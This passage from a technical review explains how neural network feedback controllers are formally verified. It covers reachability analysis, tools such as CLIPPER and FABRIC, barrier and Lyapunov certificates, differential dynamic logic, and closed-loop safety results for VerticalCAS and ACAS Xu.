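| Intervals | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zonotopes | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.422 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The set computed with intervals is 27 times too wide after three steps. After fifty steps its radius would exceed 600 million, while the true radius would be below 10⁻¹⁵. Intervals don't record which command goes with which state, so every step includes states that result from impossible pairs of the two, and the next step treats those states as reachable.

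The same loss occurs between the coordinates of a state. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier stores each set of states as an upright box. If the first set is a square, the box needed to enclose it after one step is √2 times as wide. The verifier then rotates this whole box, including the corners that the true set cannot reach, so the next box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true square has made a full turn, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. Calculating each step exactly would not prevent it in this example, because the error comes from storing the results as upright boxes.

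### Carrying formulas across several steps

One remedy is to postpone the boxing. For the turning plant, the verifier can keep each coordinate as a formula in the starting coordinates and compute a box only after the last step. Two steps take (x₀, y₀) to (−y₀, x₀), and eight steps bring it back to (x₀, y₀), so the final box is exact.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use "symbolic reachability" for this method and "concrete reachability" for boxing after every step. Their verifier, CLIPPER, links the copies of the network and the plant for all time steps into one large graph. It then bounds a late state directly as a linear function of the starting state and the disturbances, much as CROWN-family tools bound the output of a deep network. To do this, it also encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear ones.

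The formulas still leave some error because each nonlinear operation needs a linear enclosure, which depends on the range of values the operation can receive. CLIPPER takes these ranges from a concrete pass that it runs first. If the boxes in that pass are very large, the linear enclosures will be loose.

Unrolling also takes computing time, especially with large networks. Cai, Fan and Bak analysed an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera images, unrolling at most three steps at a time. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and their analysis left 3,868 neither proved safe nor refuted. Akinwande and colleagues later tested CLIPPER on the same system. It settled 1,116 of the remaining cells, partly using a simple argument about stopping distances that needs no analysis of the network, and 2,752 remain open.

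### Splitting at the start and along the way

Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds for closed loops too, but the error still grows at the same rate. In the halving loop, intervals multiply the radius of every piece by 1.5 at each step, whatever its size. With 128 pieces, the three-step bound falls from 3.375 to about 0.15, close to the true 0.125. Over fifty steps, keeping the excess below 0.1 would take more than six billion pieces. Splitting therefore works best with a method that already limits the growth.

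The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of uncertain quantities. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach split the starting set of one navigation problem into 640 pieces by cutting only along the two position coordinates. The pieces are independent, though, so a verifier can process them in parallel.

CLIPPER can also split the set of states later in the run, for example at step 15, and analyse each part separately from there. Each part needs its own ranges for the remaining steps, so CLIPPER restarts the concrete pass from that part. On two problems, with the same limit of 96 pieces, allowing later splits made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only at the start, but runs took 15 to 25% longer.

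CLIPPER can also split on neurons, but its selection rule never selected one on the competition's problems, where most of the error came from the plant. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were unstable in the first pass. For controllers of this size, better network bounds would help little unless the enclosures of the plant also improve.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. They replaced each continuous plant with a discrete one that steps from one reading to the next by Euler's rule, x⁺ = x + f(x)δ. CLIPPER produced results for ten instances, CORA for eight and immrax for seven. But four of CLIPPER's ten instances have properties that are false in the discrete version, including three that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved for the continuous plants. For these four, they reported only how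 long each tool took to compute the reachable sets. Of the eight properties that are true in the discrete version, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five.

CLIPPER's clearer gain is in speed. It proved the cruise control property in 0.5 s, while two older tools that encode the loop as a mixed-integer program took 12 s and 111 s. On the unicycle, the older tools took over an hour and over four hours, while CLIPPER took 79 s and CORA took 13 s. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster probably because of the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes and these vehicles turn.

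### Searching backwards from the unsafe set

A verifier can also work backward from the unsafe set, computing which states lead into it. If no allowed starting state is among them, the system is safe. Running the network in reverse is difficult because many different states can produce the same command. The verifier also has no information at first about where these states lie, so it has to bound the network over the entire operating range, and those bounds are loose.

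Repeating the calculation solves much of this problem. If the unsafe set in the halving loop is [3, 4] and the operating range is [−10, 10], the true predecessors are the states in [6, 8]. Interval bounds over the full range put the command in [−5, 5], and since x = x⁺ − u, the predecessors must lie in [−2, 9]. The verifier can discard everything outside [−2, 9] and bound the network again. Over this smaller range, the command lies in [−4.5, 1], so the predecessors lie in [2, 8.5]. Two more rounds give [4, 8.25] and [5, 8.125]. The first result, [−2, 9], overlaps the starting set [−1, 1], but the second, [2, 8.5], does not, so two rounds are enough to prove that no starting state enters the unsafe set in one step.

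*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends this refinement to nonlinear plants. The program uses mixed-integer programming to find the lowest and highest possible value of each state coordinate, then shrinks the range to the resulting box. It repeats this until the volume hardly changes or it has done ten rounds. In an attitude control problem with six states, the box for five backward steps was more than 2,900 times smaller in volume than the one from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP. Part of the difference arose because HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit before its bounds were tight.

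When a system is subject to disturbances, a target has two kinds of predecessor. A state may reach the target if at least one disturbance takes it there, and must reach it if every disturbance does. Proving that the system avoids danger requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach the unsafe set. Proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal, because any state wrongly included could miss it.

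Under-approximations are harder to obtain. The best method in the FABRIC study takes sample points from the over-approximation, keeps those from which the system is certain to reach the goal, and fits the largest possible box among them. Because the samples prove nothing about the points in between, the method then runs a forward analysis of the whole box and accepts the box only if the result lies inside the goal. Researchers working on aircraft collision avoidance have also searched backwards over states rounded to a grid.

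### Joining forward and backward sets

FABRIC runs the forward analysis for most of the horizon and the backward analysis for the rest. To prove safety, it checks that no forward set touches the unsafe set and that the last forward set contains no state from which the system may still enter the unsafe set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside the set of states from which the system must reach the goal. Backward steps take more computation, so they made up at most a quarter of the horizon in the tests.

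The benefit depends strongly on the problem. For the unicycle, FABRIC replaced 50 forward steps with 47 forward steps and three backward ones. With the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s, while FABRIC took 385 s to prove the goal property and 409 s to prove the avoidance property, so it was more than seven times faster for each. But a single forward analysis proves both properties at once, so the fair comparison is with the total time of FABRIC's two runs. By that measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster for this controller and about 2.2 times faster for the two smaller ones.

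On the easier cart problem, FABRIC was slower than forward analysis alone, which takes two or three seconds. On attitude control, it proved avoidance about 1.7 times faster, but took longer to prove that the system reaches its goal and about twice as long to prove both. Users must choose the number of backward steps by hand, and a poor choice could cancel the gain. So far, the method handles only discrete-time plants and ReLU networks.

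### What the tools proved in 2026

The July 2026 competition round compared CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks, several with more than one instance. CORA reached a definite verdict on 21 of 23 instances and CROWN-Reach on 21 of 22. Eight instances come from VerticalCAS, an aircraft avoidance problem whose verdicts depend on how the pilot is assumed to respond. The table shows how long each tool's proof took on some of the others. All the tools ran on the same server.

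| Problem | States | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9 s | 3 s | 66 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
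| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

No tool was best on both problems. On the quadrotor, CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which needed 1,024 pieces to reach the same result. On the less robust double pendulum, CORA stopped after six seconds without a proof, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

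For the double pendulum and the quadrotor, other tools have proved that the controllers satisfy the property, so an "unknown" result reflects only the tool's precision and the settings its developers chose. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property if each of the six uncertain starting quantities had a range one hundredth as wide, which would shrink the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume.

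No tool has yet verified the controller in the docking problem, where a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks, for forty seconds. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states it computes grows rapidly over time. Simulations in JuliaReach also suggest that the controller is correct. It may well be, but it could still break the speed limit from a starting state that nobody has simulated.

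Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear safety condition in the competition. This can't be the whole explanation, because the unsafe set isn't used to compute the reachable set and so can't make it grow uncontrollably. But the limit does leave little room for error. The worst allowed start has a speed of 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight over-approximation crosses it. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds, which lowers the highest to 0.198 m/s.

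How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of verifier. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the property about 180 times faster for the robust controller, and JuliaReach could prove it only for that one.

Frequent control steps make a proof harder even when the plant is simple. The cart-pole problem, in which a cart balances an upright pole, has a control period of 0.02 s and a horizon of ten seconds, so a verifier has to bound the network's output 500 times. CORA was the only tool to report a proof, and only for a starting set with each side shrunk to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

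The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which had the same 12 benchmarks and one more tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

All these problems are small. The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The starting sets are small too. The unicycle starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading in a range 0.01 radians wide, or about half a degree. Covering a square 10 units wide and all possible headings would take about 25 million sets of this size. At CORA's eight seconds per set, that would take more than six years on one server, even if every proof succeeded. The time horizons range from 0.4 seconds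 for one of the double pendulum controllers to 40 seconds for the spacecraft, and none of the proofs covers what happens afterwards.

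## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

The cruise control proof stops at 5.0 s, so it does not rule out a collision at 5.1 s. A longer horizon only moves the limit. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) observe in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

To remove the time limit, a verifier needs a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. In the halving loop x⁺ = 0.5x, linear relaxation with lower slope 0 showed that every state in [−1, 1] has its next state in [−1, 1]. The same bound applies at every later step, so a system that starts in [−1, 1] stays there forever. This one-step bound is enough even though it is twice as wide as the true set of next states, [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide to prove that the system stays in [−1,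 1].

### Invariant sets

Let g(x, w) be the state one control period after x, when the network controls the plant and the disturbance is w. A set S is invariant if g(x, w) lies in S for every x in S and every w in W. The system is safe at every reading, without a time limit, if

- S contains every allowed starting state;
- S is invariant;
- S contains no unsafe state.

Under sample-and-hold, the verifier must also compute a set containing every state the system can pass through between two readings, starting from any state in S, and check that this set does not overlap the unsafe set.

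The network appears only in the invariance condition, and only for one period, so no error builds up from step to step. However, the verifier has to check that period from every state in S, and S has to contain every state the system will ever pass through. A forward proof can begin from a tiny set of states.

The set of all states outside B is rarely invariant. Suppose a car is closing on a slower one at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs a gap of at least 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to match the slower car's speed without hitting it. If the gap is 8 m, the cars have not collided yet, but they will. An invariant set must exclude such states, and it is hard to find one that does so and still contains every starting state.

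### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function s describes an invariant set by its sign. In discrete time it must satisfy

s(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀

s(x) < 0 for every x in B

s(g(x, w)) ≥ 0 for every w in W and every x with s(x) ≥ 0.

The invariant set consists of the states where s is at least zero. For the halving loop with |x| ≥ 2 as the unsafe set, s(x) = 1 − x² works, because s(0.5x) = 1 − x²/4 is never smaller than s(x). Researchers often check a stricter version of the third condition, s(g(x, w)) ≥ (1 − α)s(x) with α between 0 and 1, which lets s lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step. Similarly, the continuous-time condition in the tutorial by Li and colleagues lets s fall at a rate of at most αs, so the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the state approaches the edge of the set.

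A Lyapunov function V proves more, namely that the system approaches an equilibrium x*, such as a drone hovering at its target. The conditions in discrete time are

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares V to stored energy that runs down along every trajectory. For the halving loop, V(x) = x² gives V(0.5x) = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step and κ = 0.75. Starting from x = 1, V drops from 1 to below one millionth in ten steps. Since V never rises, every set V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant, so a Lyapunov function can also prove safety.

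Disturbances usually prevent the state from settling exactly. Li and colleagues give a version for this case, in which V(g(x, w)) may exceed (1 − κ)V(x) by an amount that depends on w. If that amount is never more than ν, the set V(x) ≤ ν/κ is invariant. For example, with V(x) = x², the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.4 satisfies (0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w², which gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.32. The invariant set is then x² ≤ 0.64, so a state that starts with |x| ≤ 0.8 stays within that bound. The bound is exact here, because a constant disturbance of 0.4 drives the state toward 0.8.

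Failing to find such a function does not show that a controller is unsafe. It leaves the question open, like the verdict "unknown".

### Searching with counterexamples

For most plants nobody can write down a suitable V or s, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. This network is separate from the controller, although some methods train both together. The usual procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS):

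1. A learning program proposes a function that satisfies the conditions at a finite list of sample states.
2. A verifier searches the whole domain for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, it adds that state to the list, and the learning program tries again.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, the function is a valid certificate function.

The search can be followed by hand for a loop with two state variables, x⁺ = 0.5x + y and y⁺ = 0.5y. The learning program chooses the number c in V = x² + cy², starting with c = 1. The verifier returns the state (0, 1), whose successor is (1, 0.5), because V rises there from 1 to 1.25. V falls at this state only if c exceeds 4/3, so the learning program proposes 1.5. The verifier then returns (1, 1), where V rises from 2.5 to 2.625. V falls there only if c exceeds 5/3, so the next proposal is 2. With c = 2, the change in V over one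 step equals −0.75(x − 2y/3)² − y²/6, which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so no counterexample exists and the search ends.

Without the verifier, the learning program could have accepted a wrong function. With c = 1.777, V rises in only about 1.2% of directions from the origin, so a hundred randomly chosen directions have a 29% chance of missing all of them. V would then fall at every sample even though it rises elsewhere. The loop in this example is stable anyway, so only the proof would be wrong, but a learned controller might drive the system away from the origin at the very states that were not sampled.

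*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them. Earlier methods therefore began with a carefully tuned controller. The paper's method instead uses a first stage to find a controller and a function that nearly work. It chooses training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges. Random sampling would rarely hit this region, which for a cart-pole filled less than 1% of the final training domain.

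To save time, the second stage searches for counterexamples by following gradients towards worse violations, and it ends when several rounds find none. This search can miss counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN still has to check the finished function over the whole domain.

Another option is to train directly on the verifier's bounds. Gradient methods can improve these bounds because the bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights, and training then favours functions that are easy to verify. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that this made a model for a drone moving in a vertical plane five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

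### The excluded region and the limited domain

Verifiers usually leave out a small region around the equilibrium, because V can fall only very slightly there. In the halving loop, interval bounds for a piece [a, b] with 0 < a < b put the next state between a − b/2 and b − a/2. Unless b is less than 1.5a, these bounds cannot prove that V falls. Twelve pieces are enough to cover the range from 0.01 to 1, and twelve more extend it down to 0.0001, but no finite number of pieces reaches zero. If V is a neural network, its minimum may also lie slightly away from the equilibrium, in which case the conditions actually fail nearby.

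With V ≤ c₁ as the excluded region, the verifier proves that every run starting in a larger set V ≤ c₂ eventually enters V ≤ c₁, but not that the run converges to the equilibrium. A drone might circle its target forever at a small distance, which is often acceptable, but that distance is part of the claim. In continuous time the state cannot leave the excluded region once it enters, because V decreases everywhere on the region's edge. In discrete time a single step could take the state far outside the region, so the verifier also has to bound that step. In the halving loop even intervals are enough for this, since they map [−0.01, 0.01] to [−0.015, 0.015].

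Some verifiers also allow a small numerical tolerance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that checks its conditions to a chosen accuracy outside an excluded set. Even a tiny tolerance can matter over unlimited time. In one of the tutorial's examples, the verifier must show that the next value of V is below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. The tolerance is harmless there because V keeps falling until it is about 10⁻⁵. If the condition were only that the next value is below V + 10⁻⁶, V could rise slowly without limit.

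A correct certificate also applies only within its domain. For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x³, the function V = x² decreases everywhere in the box [−1, 1] except at zero, and every run that starts in the box converges to zero. A run that starts outside the box at x = 2 goes to 4, then 32, and grows without bound.

It is not enough for V to fall throughout the box, because the state might leave the box while V falls. With V = 100x² + y², a step from (0.1, 1) to (0, 1.2) lowers V from 2 to 1.44 but crosses the edge of a box that ends at y = 1. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check, for every x in the box, that

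V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in the box.

The certified region is then the part of the box where V is below ρ. It may be much smaller than the box.

### Certified functions in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most groups checked neural certificate functions with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) still uses an SMT solver, and builds V as the sum of a quadratic term and a network. In the two-stage study, Li and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with splitting, was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. Their certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods.

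Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, report run times for six barrier networks. Their problems are in continuous time, where the barrier condition depends on the network's gradient, so they extended linear bound propagation to bound the gradient as well as the output. Their program divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits a piece across its longest edge whenever the bounds are inconclusive. The plants include one with two state variables and a cart-pole with four.

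| Neurons per hidden layer | Pieces examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

All six proofs succeeded on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. The largest network took roughly ten to twenty times as long per piece as the others, but by far the longest run was for a small network whose proof needed three million pieces. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* addresses this long running time with bounds that also use the function's higher derivatives. Each piece takes longer to check, but the tighter bounds leave far fewer pieces.

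Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions, which guarantee only that in every state of the set at least one available command keeps the system inside. This is weaker than proving that a particular learned controller is safe. Either a verifier must also show that the controller chooses such a command, or another program must choose one. The proof also assumes that the command can change at any instant, but a sample-and-hold controller can change it only at each new reading.

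The systems remain small, because the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Proving a set of permitted actions safe

A person who understands the plant can sometimes write down an invariant set directly. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for stating and proving claims about programs that control physical motion. Its programs can contain differential equations and free choices. In simplified form, the claim for a cruise control is

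starting conditions → [(choose an acceleration; drive for at most T seconds)*] gap > 0.

The star means that the part in brackets repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the gap is positive after every possible run. The user proves this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X using a loop invariant, which is a formula for an invariant set and must meet the same three conditions as S. The period T and the limits on braking and acceleration are symbols rather than numbers, so the proof is not specific to one car.

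The controller in this model is a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state, rather than a network. Full braking is always allowed. Any other acceleration is allowed if the car could keep it for a whole period and still brake in time. Suppose again that the car is closing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and that the period T is 1 s. If it coasts, it uses 10 m in the first second and 10 m for braking, so the gap must exceed 20 m. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it uses 11 m in the first second, reaches 12 m/s and needs another 14.4 m to brake, so the gap must exceed 25.4 m. At 22 m, the envelope therefore permits coasting but not this acceleration.

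VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, connects the envelope to a network. It uses the existing tool ModelPlex to turn the proved model into a formula, which engineers can also run as a monitor in the vehicle. The formula is true only if the envelope permits a given action in a given state. A network verifier then searches the invariant set for a state in which the network outputs a forbidden action. In the example, the state with a 22 m gap would be a counterexample if the network output 2 m/s². If no counterexample exists, every run of the network is also a run of the envelope, so the proof for unlimited time also covers the network.

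The verifier analyses only a single pass through the network, without a flowpipe or unrolling. The proof still depends on the dL model's assumptions, including that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. It would therefore not cover the braking car in the competition's cruise control problem. The theorem also assumes exact network arithmetic, while a real computer rounds.

### From polynomial conditions to network verifiers

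Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a simple logical form. The formulas from dL contain squares and products, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and they combine many cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, to translate them.

Mosaic first encloses each curved condition between straight pieces. It then divides the input space into regions where the same conditions apply throughout, and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region in one query. This grouping keeps an ordinary verifier, nnenum, from analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For the aircraft problem below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while simply rewriting the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

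Some counterexamples that nnenum returns exist only because of the straight-line approximation. To identify these, Mosaic finds the region around each counterexample where no unit switches between on and off, so the network is linear there. An SMT solver can then test the original curved conditions exactly, with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. Mosaic is therefore complete as well as sound for such networks.

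### Aircraft that climb and descend

The main test was VerticalCAS, the aircraft avoidance problem also used in the closed-loop competition. Its networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either, to prevent a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The previous advice determines which network is active. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the loop invariant from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues, and analysed eight networks for an intruder in level flight. They covered height differences up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds of the pilot's own aircraft up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until the possible collision.

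| Previous advice | Verdict | Total time | Counterexample regions | First found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
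| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

Six of the eight networks are unsafe. A forbidden action alone shows only that the network leaves the envelope, which might be stricter than necessary, but Teuber and colleagues also give concrete encounters that end in a near collision. In one, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and the near collision follows six seconds later.

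The other two networks are safe only within limits. The analysis ignores the message "clear of conflict", meaning that the pilot need not act, so the proof does not cover a network that gives this message too early. Teuber and colleagues also found crashes for both networks when the intruder climbs or descends, but their search was not exhaustive, so it cannot show how common such cases are. The proof for the "do not climb" network needed the exact check of counterexamples, because the linear approximation alone would have left false alarms.

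Another of their cases shows that a controller can perform well on average and still be unsafe. They trained a network to steer an airship in random winds, and it did very well in tests. They then proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts make it fail.

### How much work each route leaves to people

To make a proof by hand, someone has to find the envelope and the invariant and guide the theorem prover, which was a research project in itself for aircraft collision avoidance. Tools can now generate some envelopes automatically. Either way, the plant has to be simple enough to describe in formulas that a person or a program can reason about. The same envelope works for every controller of that plant, so after retraining a network, an engineer only has to repeat the network check. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks against a single envelope.

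A learned certificate function doesn't require knowing an invariant in advance, and the final proof is automatic. The manual work is in the training, which Vertovec and colleagues call "inherently challenging and somewhat heuristic". They trained in two phases with a weighted sum of four objectives, and used an automatic search to tune the settings. A new plant generally requires training and verifying again, as does a new controller if the certificate function is tied to the old one.

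Network size limits both routes, but the limit applies to different networks. The largest controller that Teuber and colleagues verified, a VerticalCAS network, has 270 neurons, compared with about 30 in similar work on unlimited time before 2024. The barrier networks of Vertovec and colleagues have up to 512 neurons, but they describe the safe set and don't control anything. An envelope proved by hand can handle more complicated motion than a grid of pieces, provided someone has already worked out when a manoeuvre is still safe. Even then, the network has to stay inside the envelope, and few do. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of learned controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

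## Network properties and collision safety: the ACAS Xu case

The VerticalCAS networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. Researchers built 45 neural networks for an early prototype of it, which have become one of the most widely used test cases in network verification. Since 2017, verifiers have proved many properties of the networks one at a time. In 2022, two researchers analysed the whole closed loop and found that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a collision.

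### A table compressed into 45 networks

Once a second, the prototype chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Its designers scored each advisory in advance for a large grid of encounters and stored the scores in a table, where the lowest score marks the best advisory. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a thinned-out version needs about two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 45 networks that approximate the table need less than 3 MB.

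Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder): the distance between them, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the difference in their headings, the speed of each, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which network is used, with one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

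The networks do not reproduce the table exactly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with a version of the table. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of states where it advises no turn, but in only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for one. This table has ten values of τ and the networks have nine, so they may have been trained on a different version, which could explain some of the disagreements. Not every disagreement is dangerous, because an encounter can have more than one safe turn.

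### What the standard properties say

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with their own solver. Property 3 requires that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. It covers cases where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the headings are almost opposite, and the ownship is flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. The solver proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

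The solver also proved property 4, about a slower aircraft ahead, for the same 42 networks. Property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks, taking 2.7 hours per network on average, and timed out on the other four.

These are open-loop properties. They relate a range of inputs to the output of a single pass through one network. They leave out how the aircraft responds and what the system advises next. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property because it depends on both.

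A network can satisfy Property 3 and the aircraft can still collide. At the stated speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so if they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 s. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 12 ft to the side. The property also accepts a turn in either direction, and it does not cover the network's advice when the aircraft were 20,000 ft apart and a turn could have prevented a collision.

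A network can also violate a property without creating danger. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory and may continue a turn that is no longer necessary.

Researchers still use Property 2 to test verifiers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes it as requiring the network not to choose "clear of conflict". Taken literally, this would require a turn to avoid a slow aircraft more than nine nautical miles away. The change in meaning hardly affects comparisons of verifiers' speed, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who took the result as evidence about aircraft.

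### Searching backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions over its whole operating range, including ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s and all headings. They search backward from the unsafe states, and they change the controller so that it rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a program can run it on each one instead of bounding its output.

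The plant model is deliberately idealized. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship also flies at a constant speed, knows both aircraft's positions and speeds perfectly, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have no vertical separation left. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

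The search works as follows:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east.
2. For each set, compute where the two aircraft were one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following.
3. Find the grid cells that these earlier states overlap. Run the network on each cell, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before, and keep the cells where it gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
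4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the rounded system can go from an allowed start to a collision. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the states that remain.
5. If no states remain, no allowed start leads to this unsafe set.

With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the first step produces 1,267,200 sets, one for each combination of 4 positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 advisories and 2 vertical cases (the aircraft either fly at the same altitude or are closing a vertical gap).

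In one example set, the ownship is 0 to 500 ft east and 0 to 500 ft north of the intruder. It is flying north at 100 to 200 ft/s without turning, and the intruder is flying east at 1,000 to 1,100 ft/s. One second earlier, the ownship was 1,000 to 1,600 ft east of the intruder, and between 200 ft south and 400 ft north of it. These positions overlap four cells of the grid. The program runs the five possible networks on the midpoint of each cell, which takes 20 runs. It discards each combination of network and cell that produces a turn advisory, because the ownship was flying straight.

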